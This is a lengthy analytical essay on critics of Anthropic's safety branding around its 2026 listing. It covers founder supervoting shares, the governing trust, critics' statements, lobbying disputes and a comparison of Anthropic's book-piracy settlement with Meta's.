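The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. According to the October prospectus, a company that the seven co-founders own together holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

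If every public shareholder voted one way and the founders voted the other, the founders would win. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes divide in the same proportion as the public's, so a 60–40 split among public shareholders would produce a 60–40 result. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in their joint company. Issuing more stock does not dilute it.

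The founders' votes also don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg reports that they hold about 240 million ordinary shares each, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly a tenth of it. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

A sympathetic reader can see this as a safety measure. People who have given away most of their shares lose less when they turn down a profitable release, and no hedge fund can vote them out for it. Anthropic makes roughly this case in its prospectus, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

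The defence works only if the founders are the people most likely to choose safety. Founder control reduces the danger from investors, but it also protects founders who mistakenly come to believe that staying ahead of rivals matters more than caution. Thompson's argument that sincere believers can talk themselves into profitable decisions applies more strongly to people whom shareholders cannot remove.

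Founder control also guards against a different threat from the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Investors there had no votes to use against the directors, but they and the employees won by threatening to withdraw money and labour, which no class of shares can prevent. Anthropic's staff may also have a formal way to win, since Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. If nearly all of them sided with the founders against the trustees, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman, the trust could lose under the company's rules.

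An earlier version of the arrangement gave investors a similar power. According to Fortune, a paper comparing the two companies favors Anthropic's model over OpenAI's, and the key difference is that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. That power is valuable to investors if the trust governs badly, but someone who wants the trust to withstand investors would see it as the trust's main defect.

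Some of the dispute about Anthropic's shares has little to do with AI. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders of social networks and software companies also like to keep control, and investors have complained about it for years. Technology companies with more than one class of stock have on average beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after going public. Those returns explain why investors tolerate founder control, but they don't prove that it is good for companies, since successful founders may simply be able to demand it.

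The filing also discloses an arrangement that is harder to defend as a safety measure. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee. The trust was supposed to make the board more independent of the managers, but its control of the board gave Anthropic the legal basis to let a manager help pick director candidates.

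### What public officials asked for

The first prominent demand from a public official came from Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees pension money. In October 2026 he asked Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) adds that Levine addressed the letter to Dario Amodei, who had called for an industry-wide slowdown in developing the most advanced models.

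Levine's request covered both governance and safety, so he did not have to infer anything about dangerous models from a financial scandal. Anthropic also linked governance and safety in the prospectus it filed later that month. The company contacted him within days, according to a post on X relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). It went ahead with the listing on 19 November.

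State officials made their demands later, after the issue had shifted from whether Anthropic should sell shares to how soon index funds should have to buy them. On 7 December the treasurers of Massachusetts, New Mexico, Illinois and Washington, and Maryland's comptroller, wrote to the index providers Nasdaq and FTSE Russell. They wanted the providers to delay adding Anthropic to their indexes that month and to reconsider how quickly any very large new company can join. BNN Bloomberg's *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026) reports that they cited the volatile trading in SpaceX shares after index providers rushed to add that company.

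*US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic's index entry* (Stan, 2026) reports that the officials also criticised Anthropic itself. In their letters, they objected that its governance keeps power with the co-founders and that it has committed to heavy spending on computing. Both are reasons for a pension fund to worry about the share price. Anthropic declined to comment.

Levine also signed the December letter to FTSE Russell, an index provider. The reported complaints in that letter were about volatility, founder control and spending, though he had raised safety when he wrote to an AI developer in October. His opinion of Anthropic probably hadn't changed much in those two months, but he was asking a different organization for something different. A critic's silence about safety in one document is therefore poor evidence that the critic sees no connection to safety.

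### A reputation for good governance

Governance might also be a domain of its own, separate from safety, as in Janney and Gove's study of option backdating, where investors were harsher on companies known for good governance. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a reputation for governance to lose as well as one for safety, and a governance scandal unrelated to safety could still damage the first.

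The comparison with backdating fits the accusations against Altman better than it fits Anthropic's share structure. Executives who backdated options concealed something that enriched them. The attorneys general suspect a similar combination of private gain and poor disclosure at OpenAI, though OpenAI has no public share price that could fall. Anthropic told investors in advance that public shareholders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote, so investors who objected could refuse to buy or pay less. An unpopular arrangement that a company discloses before it sells shares to the public is not the kind of misconduct Janney and Gove studied.

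Their result would apply if Anthropic later broke its own rules, for instance if the founders pressed the trustees to leave a seat empty. Investors might forgive this at a company whose founder had never promised independent oversight, but at Anthropic it would breach a safeguard the company had advertised.

### Which crises count as safety matters

Sorting the crises by their effect on who can stop a model gives a mixed answer.

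| Crisis | Main complaint | Effect on who can stop a model | Best classed as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's removal and return | Dishonesty toward the board | Removed most of the directors who had acted against him | Inside the safety domain |
| OpenAI's 2025 restructuring | Loss of nonprofit control | Rewrote the foundation's powers | Inside |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Self-dealing and misuse of a charity | None in the end | Mostly an ordinary dispute |
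| Altman's personal investments | Self-dealing | None shown | Ordinary dispute |
| Weakness of Anthropic's trust | Lack of power and openness | Determines whether the trust can act | Inside |
| Founders' 50.1% share | Too much power for insiders | Matters where founders and staff can overrule the trust | Divided |
| Anthropic's entry into stock indexes | Risk to pension savers | None | Ordinary dispute |

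The 2023 crisis is the hardest of these cases to classify. The directors accused Altman of dishonesty, and the review found no safety concern behind the dismissal, so a classification by cause would put the crisis outside the safety domain. But OpenAI had presented the board's independence as a precaution, and the public saw how little power that independence gave the board against a united staff. Critics who cite the crisis against the safety brand are pointing to the failure of a safeguard the company had advertised. This is not a conversion in the strict sense, because their argument doesn't depend on misconduct from another domain.

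*Musk v. OpenAI* could have become a safety matter, whatever Musk's motives were, if a judge had restored the old structure and so changed who controlled releases. The founders' share at Anthropic raises two separate issues. A shareholder who resents having no say over executive pay has an ordinary governance complaint, but the fear that founders and staff could override the trustees during a dispute over a model is a safety concern.

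The critics mostly followed these lines. The attorneys general and state treasurers kept to financial issues, and the people who questioned Anthropic's trust worried about whether it could restrain the company. This supports the domain-match hypothesis only modestly, because officials have professional reasons to stay within their remit and the LessWrong writers were interested in AI risk before they read any trust documents.

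Even critics who care about safety do not always raise governance. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine complaints about Anthropic's recent conduct, which Mowshowitz reproduces. They include its spending on computing, its weaker commitments to pause development and its draft of a federal AI law. Calvin did not mention the trust or the plan to give the founders extra votes, although The Information had reported that plan two months earlier. Amodei's reply also focused on conduct, listing costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and supporting export controls. He argued that a company showing how to build AI responsibly has more influence on the industry when it is a leader in the field.

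## Who says the safety branding is hollow, and on what grounds?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short attack on the company's safety brand. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its safety brand to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

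They do not mention pirated books, Reddit's posts, exit agreements or the founders' extra votes. A judge had approved the $1.5 billion book settlement only four months earlier, so the drafters could easily have cited that famous scandal. The domain-match hypothesis predicts this omission, but the list of signatories suggests another reason for it.

### A text that everyone could sign

The statement's website at first named 92 people. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 had signed by the evening of 19 November, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone could sign through a web form, so the total is weak evidence of how common the opinion is. The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and the other signatories endorsed the grounds it chose.

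The signatories' backgrounds are more informative than their number. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists (who want AI built as fast as possible) among them. Signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

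Several signatories had good reason to bring up book piracy. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, Joanne Harris and Chuck Wendig are novelists, and Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained, which certifies AI models trained on licensed material. But Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who has argued for decades that copyright is too strict, also signed. He or the accelerationists might have refused to sign if the text had mentioned piracy. The drafters may therefore have left copyright out to keep the coalition together, whatever they thought it proved about safety.

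Rasenberger may also have stopped believing Anthropic's safety claims because of the books and then signed a statement about self-improving AI, and nobody reading the statement could tell. Her public comments fit the hypothesis slightly better, since her guild treated the settlement as a dispute over authors' work and she has now endorsed a separate complaint about safety.

Gary Marcus and Noah Giansiracusa also signed the joint statement. In their own writing, both used the dispute over the imitation of Johansson's voice to question whether Altman should lead OpenAI, but that argument doesn't appear in the statement. The grounds critics give depend partly on the format, and a three-sentence statement leaves little room for a second line of attack.

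### How well the charges hold up

The accusation of racing concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety objects that Anthropic warns about this while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic has not hidden either position, so critics have little reason to call it hypocritical under the false-signalling theory. They have more reason under the theory of undeserved benefits, because the company may win people's trust by describing a danger that it then helps create.

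Anthropic argues that a careful company can do more good by competing than by staying out. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful and a safe developer can succeed commercially. This answers the complaint that Anthropic builds dangerous technology at all. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about self-improvement, because a company that shows rivals how to test a model carefully may also show them how quickly AI can build its successor.

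The charge about weakened pledges is the most damaging of the three if the domain-match hypothesis is right, because it concerns a promise about safety. Constantin reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its rivals did not. The claim that this was done "quietly" is harder to defend, because Jared Kaplan gave a public reason for the change and reporters covered it. The signatories may have had other changes in mind, but they give no example.

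Anthropic's lobbying is harder to judge, because some critics say the company wants too little regulation and others say it wants too much. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken AI safety bills. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that was hurting start-ups, according to Market Briefs' *Anthropic CEO Fires Back After Trump Officials Call Company "Fear-Mongers"* (2025). Regulatory capture means influencing rules, or the officials who make them, to serve a company's interests.

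The phrase "self-serving regulation" covers both complaints. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, can read it as a charge that Anthropic protects itself from strict laws, which for her is a safety matter. An accelerationist can read it as a charge that Anthropic wants strict laws to hold back everyone else, which may be ordinary anti-competitive conduct to them. Their signatures show that they distrust the company, but not that they agree about what it did wrong.

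Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law, which leaked in October 2026, looks better or worse depending on the standard a critic applies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, found it stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, but thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company already advocated into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company ultimately wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answers that people understand a circulated bill to be what a company is asking for.

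Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A company can compromise later, but if it opens with a compromise, legislators will probably treat that as the most it wants. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, because a company that cares about safety can still misjudge what Congress will accept or overvalue a single national standard.

### Unsafe, insincere or insufficient

Some critics who say that Anthropic is unsafe do not say that its safety branding is hollow. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that the company has worked to build a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate. He thinks a developer can be better than the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed. He also thinks a reader's verdict should depend on how hard the technical problems are. Anthropic looks good if competent people who care about safety can solve them,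 but its sincerity will not be enough if they are much harder than that.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Someone could believe this without doubting the company's honesty, simply because Anthropic is ahead. The developer that first builds an uncontrollable system causes the disaster even if it ran more tests than anyone else. Adler was also reporting other researchers' beliefs, and he did not say how many held them.

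Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that both the company and its competitors were failing to act responsibly, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He also accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

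That reply compares Anthropic with its rivals, while Coxon was complaining about all of them. Both could be right, because even if every developer is reckless, the most careful one can truthfully advertise that it is more careful than the rest. Safety branding strictly means no more than that, but a customer who hears "safe" will probably take it to mean more.

In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore treats the safety brand itself as the misconduct. She writes that Anthropic does the same harm as every company trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by persuading people that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. Her argument doesn't depend on scandals outside safety. By her reasoning, a spotless record on copyright and employment would make matters worse, because it would make the reassurance more convincing.

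*The MisAnthropic Statement* includes a milder form of the same idea. Its preamble concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but justifies singling Anthropic out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". This is an almost pure hypocrisy penalty, since what sets Anthropic apart is its claim to be better, not its conduct. The misconduct is also in the same domain as the claim, and Koch and colleagues found that a good record backfired in such cases.

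Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, counts the harm that current chatbots can do, including through ordinary errors, as a safety issue. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic has neglected this harm and concentrated on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy. According to the article, people have used Claude in fraud schemes, attempts to write malware and a theft of Mexican government data. Khlaaf says the company is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing.

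These harms fall inside the safety domain because a model helped to cause them. Khlaaf's complaint shows that a brand can look hollow to someone who accepts every claim the company makes about catastrophic risk but has always cared more about other risks. Her complaint is close to the scope argument that some authors make about copyright. She doesn't go as far as they do, because fraud committed with Claude is plainly a harm the model can do to people.

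### Where outside misconduct enters the case

Among the critics, Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, draws most directly on misconduct outside safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a long essay he published in late 2025. Much of his case is still about safety. He says Anthropic has never explained how it would decide to stop building larger models. He also considers its governance weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and complains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose at least one director with no visible interest in catastrophic risk.

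He then says that Anthropic gave up its non-disparagement clauses only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice, and that a co-founder's statement about the clauses was "a straightforward lie". He offers this as evidence about whether people can trust the company, so his criticism relies on the honesty argument.

Oliver Habryka had used the same phrase about a lie in 2024, so he and Samin are not two independent witnesses. Samin's argument that Anthropic has weakened its commitments and has no clear rule for stopping doesn't depend on the severance clauses, though they make it easier to believe. Without the complaints about safety, his essay would show only that the company used a common severance term and described it badly.

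Samin also signed the November 2026 statement, which includes the charge about weakened pledges but not the one about concealed clauses. Like Marcus and Giansiracusa, he gave broader grounds when he wrote alone.

A smaller dispute about candour concerns effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, says the company has played down its ties to the movement. According to Nolan, many of Anthropic's early employees came from effective altruism.

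This complaint falls outside the safety domain because having friends in a philanthropic movement doesn't make a model more dangerous. One commenter on the post wrote that honest communication seems important for maintaining trust. Others sympathised with people who avoid the label when they suspect a journalist of planning a hostile article, or worried that the movement would lose support if those who had benefited from it kept quiet. Even readers who care a great deal about AI risk discussed loyalty and gratitude at least as much as doubts about Anthropic's safety tests.

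Anthropic cannot easily reject all arguments about character or honesty, because its founders seem to have relied on such an argument when they left OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left partly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. If untrustworthy leaders were a good reason to doubt OpenAI's handling of AI, then evidence that Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy is a reason to doubt Anthropic's, even when it comes from a dispute over contracts or books.

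### Opponents who think the danger is exaggerated

Safety campaigners attack the brand because they think Anthropic does too little about a real danger, while Sacks thought the company was exaggerating the danger for gain. Market Briefs traces the quarrel to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had said he worried that AI was "somewhat unpredictable". Trump officials called his comments fear-mongering.

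Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, alleging that it issued safety warnings to win rules that suited it. Regulatory capture can happen in any industry, but here the alleged misconduct was the warnings themselves, not an unrelated scandal that cast doubt on them. His charge is about motive, and the best evidence for it would be a case in which the company asked for a rule that hurt competitors and did little for safety.

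He also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Political bias in a chatbot does not obviously bear on whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Amodei answered this complaint separately, citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Anthropic's main model at the time was less biased than models from most other major providers. He also said the company supported start-ups and American leadership in AI.

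Left-wing protesters had different grounds. On the morning of the listing, members of climate groups, the New York branch of the Democratic Socialists of America and other organisations gathered outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Their signs included "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*). On the same day in San Francisco, more than 100 people, including Coxon, stood outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

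The two crowds protested Anthropic on the same day, but their complaints were mostly different. Someone who objects to billionaires or to a public bailout doesn't need to show that Anthropic's safety work is fake, since the objection would also apply to a sincere company. The San Francisco protesters did have to take a position on safety, because they were asking Anthropic to stop something it says it can do carefully.

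### Rivals and reporters

Anthropic's rivals have openly opposed it on policy. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led a letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed even though they too depend on selling access to closed models.

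The letter about regulation helps explain some of the later signatures, though it did not attack any company's safety brand. The signatories of the statement against Anthropic include Thomas Wolf, who co-founded Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models; Joseph Jacks, who founded OSS Capital, which invests in open-source companies; and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs a different AI company. They may be right about Anthropic, but they would also gain if customers and legislators stopped trusting it. The same is true of Reddit and the music publishers, who attacked Anthropic's safety brand while suing the company.

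Reporters tend to take their grounds for criticism from whoever made the news that day, as they did when Reddit sued. When the coalition published its statement, Constantin set out the three charges about safety, and *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) led with critics who said the company had backed away from its promises about regulation.

### The critics compared

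The critics below are a hand-picked sample of people and groups who prominently attacked Anthropic or its safety brand. Half of the attacks date from September to November 2026, around the share sale, when campaigners had a special reason to talk about safety.

| Critic | Standing | Date | Main grounds inside safety | Main grounds outside safety | Outside grounds used as proof about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
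| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Coalition led by a safety nonprofit | November 2026 | Racing to self-improving AI, weaker pledges, lobbying | Commercial and political ambition | Only together with the safety charges |
| Mikhail Samin | Safety campaigner | Late 2025 | Weaker commitments, no clear rule for stopping | Concealed exit clauses and a misleading account of them | Yes, through the honesty argument |
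| Mowshowitz | Independent writer on AI risk | October 2026 | Draft AI law, inadequate safety culture | None central | No |
| Elmore | Director of PauseAI US | Undated | Building superintelligence and reassuring the public about it | None central | No |
| Jacob Coxon | Former Anthropic researcher | September 2026 | Irresponsible development across the industry | None central | No |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Scientist at a research institute | 2026 | Neglect of harm from current models | None central | No |
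| David Sacks | White House adviser | October 2025 | Exaggerated warnings | Regulatory capture, political bias | Capture yes, bias not clearly |
| Nasdaq protesters | Climate and left-wing groups | November 2026 | A call to freeze AI | Concentrated wealth, fear of a bailout | Not in their slogans |

The safety advocates mostly base their criticism on safety. The one clear exception, Samin, uses exit clauses, which are closely related to safety. Nobody in the table relies mainly on copyright, but this is not very significant, because people who study AI risk have direct evidence about pledges and models and little need for a weaker argument about books.

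A more serious problem is that these critics were chosen because they attacked Anthropic, whereas the domain-match hypothesis is about how people react to a scandal. Suppose reporters and commentators write 1,000 pieces about a copyright settlement, and 200 of them, or 20%, treat it as proof that the developer's safety claims are empty. That would be enough to cast doubt on the hypothesis. But if other critics write 3,800 attacks on the brand over pledges and self-improving AI, the copyright pieces make up only 5% of all the attacks, and someone who read only the attacks would conclude that copyright hardly mattered.

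A fair count would therefore start with the scandal. Researchers could collect everything a fixed set of newspapers and forums published about the *Bartz* settlement, count the pieces that mention safety, and then separate those that treat the piracy as evidence that the safety branding is hollow from those that just describe Anthropic as a safety-focused company. They would also need to leave out pieces that only quote a plaintiff, or they could count one law firm's phrase as dozens of separate opinions.

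## Did safety-branded developers pay more than others for the same conduct?

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the largest copyright payment on public record, but the company's safety brand probably doesn't explain the settlement's size. Meta, which doesn't market itself on safety, also took books from shadow libraries, but it won the main ruling in its best-known case and was still fighting related claims in October 2026. The outcomes differ mostly because of how many books each case covered and how American law sets damages.

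Calling a company a fraud does it little harm unless a court, investor, customer or employee acts differently as a result. Even then, that harm is a hypocrisy penalty only if a developer without a safety brand would have suffered less for the same conduct.

### The same pirate libraries

Meta staff downloaded nearly 82 terabytes of data from Library Genesis and other shadow libraries to train its Llama models, according to court records described in McKay's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Is a Pyrrhic Victory for Authors*. Employees called Library Genesis "a data set we know to be pirated", and one researcher wrote that using pirated material "should be beyond our ethical threshold". Some people at Meta therefore knew at the time that this was wrong, as Anthropic's archive team did.

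Later filings make Meta's conduct look more like Anthropic's. PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, reports in *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen by direct download* that Meta admitted in August 2026 to downloading parts of Library Genesis both directly and by torrent, and that some data had been uploaded. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) reports that one engineer directly downloaded about 7 million Library Genesis files in 2023. Anthropic downloaded about the same number of books in total, although some of Meta's files may have been duplicates.

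Benjamin Mann, who downloaded Library Genesis for Anthropic in 2021, testified that he had also downloaded it in 2019, when he worked at OpenAI.

| Developer | Safety brand when it took the books? | Known downloads | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | About seven million books from two shadow libraries | Settled with a class of authors for $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Yes | Library Genesis, according to Mann | Copyright suits by authors and newspapers unresolved |
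| Meta | No | Nearly 82 terabytes from several shadow libraries | Won on fair use against thirteen authors, with other claims pending |

OpenAI also markets itself on safety but has not had a large bill, which suggests that a safety brand alone is not enough to bring one. OpenAI may still get one. City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* describes Anthropic's remaining copyright exposure as narrower than OpenAI's.

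### Why Anthropic's bill was so large

Copyright owners can claim statutory damages without proving a financial loss, and Anthropic faced $750 to $150,000 per work. The total therefore depends heavily on how many works are in the case, which depends on whether a judge certifies a class, allowing a few plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

Alsup certified a class in the case against Anthropic, so losing at trial would have cost the company at least $362 million and possibly the full $72 billion. The potential damages were even higher before the list of works was final. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, the case covered as many as 7 million books, which at $150,000 each would come to just over $1 trillion.

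*Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the law professor Ed Lee, who saw "at least the potential for business-ending liability" if Anthropic lost. Anthropic told a court that it felt "inordinate pressure" to settle.

A company with no reputation to protect might have paid the same. The settlement was about 2% of the maximum award, so a 2% chance of the maximum would have had an expected cost equal to the whole settlement, before counting any chance of a smaller award. Anthropic's safety brand could have added to the pressure if its lawyers feared that jurors would punish it for hypocrisy, but the size of the payment makes sense without that fear.

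The main case against Meta, *Kadrey v. Meta*, was much smaller because Judge Vince Chhabria's June 2025 ruling covered only thirteen authors. If each had owned ten eligible books and won the maximum for every book, Meta would have owed $19.5 million. The authors lost on the training claim. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Chhabria found Meta's use of the books so transformative that the authors needed to win decisively on harm to the market for their work, and they had offered no evidence of it.

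Authors who left the Anthropic settlement provide an even better comparison, because the company, its brand and the piracy are the same. More than 100 of them sued in June 2026 over nearly 500 works, according to a press release from EIN Presswire (2026). They could win at most about $75 million in statutory damages, roughly a thousandth of the maximum for the class. Anthropic was no less exposed to a charge of hypocrisy in this second case, so the number of works explains the gap.

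Meta could still have to pay a sum like Anthropic's. The plaintiffs in *Hobbs v. Meta* want to represent a class. In October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to take certain shadow-library collections or to use torrents, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted in July 2023.

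If Meta settles with a class for about $3,000 per work, that would be weak evidence that Anthropic's brand made no difference, because lawyers already treat Anthropic's settlement as a starting point. Experts told Nolan in 2025 that it would probably serve as an anchor for other developers. Their settlements could therefore include any extra amount that Anthropic paid to protect its reputation.

The number of lawsuits is no better a measure of a penalty. Fortune (2026) counted five music copyright suits against Anthropic, two of them from BMG and Round Hill Music, which used different lawyers from the other publishers. But Hixson's order covers five suits against Meta, and *Hobbs* is a sixth. Once evidence of torrenting becomes public in one case, other copyright owners can use it, whatever the developer has said about safety.

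### How reporters covered the two companies

Nolan and McKay both covered the settlement when Anthropic announced it and mentioned Meta's use of the same library. Neither treated Anthropic's piracy as worse because the company markets itself on safety. The messages McKay quoted from Meta's staff were more embarrassing than those he quoted from Anthropic's. The worst he quoted from Amodei was a complaint that acquiring books legally was a "legal/practice/business slog".

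Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said in her statement on the copyright settlement that the company remained "committed to developing safe AI systems". This could be a stock phrase or an attempt to benefit from the safety brand during a scandal. Either way, Anthropic has less reason to object when critics connect the scandal to safety, because it mentioned safety itself.

Two articles are a very small sample, and both covered a legal agreement. Gizmodo was harsher about Anthropic's image when Reddit sued the company. A proper comparison would match reports on Anthropic and Meta by outlet and type of event, since reporters write differently about a settlement than about an accusation.

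### What investors did

In early September 2025, the same week it announced the settlement, Anthropic said it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The payment to authors was more than a tenth of the new money but only about 0.8% of the valuation. These figures don't show how investors reacted to the scandal. Alsup's ruling had been public since June and the two sides had agreed on terms in August, so some investors may already have allowed for a large payment.

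Anthropic's value then rose more than fivefold. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that the company raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI had valued itself at $852 billion in March, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*.

This rules out a catastrophic loss of confidence but not a moderate penalty. If the piracy had reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, the loss would have been nearly $10 billion, more than six times the cost of the settlement. Nobody could detect a loss of that size in a company whose value was rising so fast.

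Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them for $83 each, and they closed at just over $97, up about 17%, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The major American indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) compares with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

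A first-day rise is poor evidence about reputation. It shows that some buyers were willing to pay more than the offer price, but that price could already reflect the piracy, the governance disputes and the safety criticism, which were all public before it was set. Altman said the same week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, which would have helped almost any large developer. OpenAI's listing, planned for 2027, may allow a better comparison, but only between two companies that have marketed themselves on safety.

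The listing's one direct link to the piracy was that it made the last $450 million of the settlement due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The payment was about half of 1% of what Anthropic had just raised.

Settling may have made Anthropic more attractive to investors. Tamlin Bason, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told City AM that unresolved copyright suits are a central risk for AI companies going public because the possible cost is hard to estimate. By paying the authors, Anthropic replaced a potentially ruinous risk with a known sum it could afford. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, told Nolan in 2025 that it was a "modest settlement" that didn't threaten the company's viability or competitive position.

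### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus lists both copyright and governance as risks. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, reproduces part of the copyright warning. Anthropic defends its own practice as fair use but says that courts have not authoritatively settled how some copyright doctrines apply to training modern AI models. Meta could give its shareholders much the same warning, so the passage doesn't indicate that Anthropic expects a harsher penalty than other developers.

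Anthropic warns that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The warning concerns shareholders' rights rather than dangerous AI.

Anthropic's warning about political backlash is more distinctive. According to Stanciuc, the company lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff as possible results. A safety brand can therefore harm a developer without any scandal. Anthropic would face these risks for annoying people who disagree with its positions even if it had never downloaded pirated books.

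Copyright doesn't seem to have been a major concern for Mowshowitz, a close observer of AI safety, when he read the prospectus. None of the ten main conclusions at the start of his review is about copyright. Two are about who controls the company, and several others are about money. He also makes a complaint about safety, accusing Anthropic of playing down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal company.

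### Customers, staff and public opinion

Customers did not leave Anthropic in large numbers after the settlement. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan. At the 2026 rate, the full cost of the settlement equaled about 17 days of revenue.

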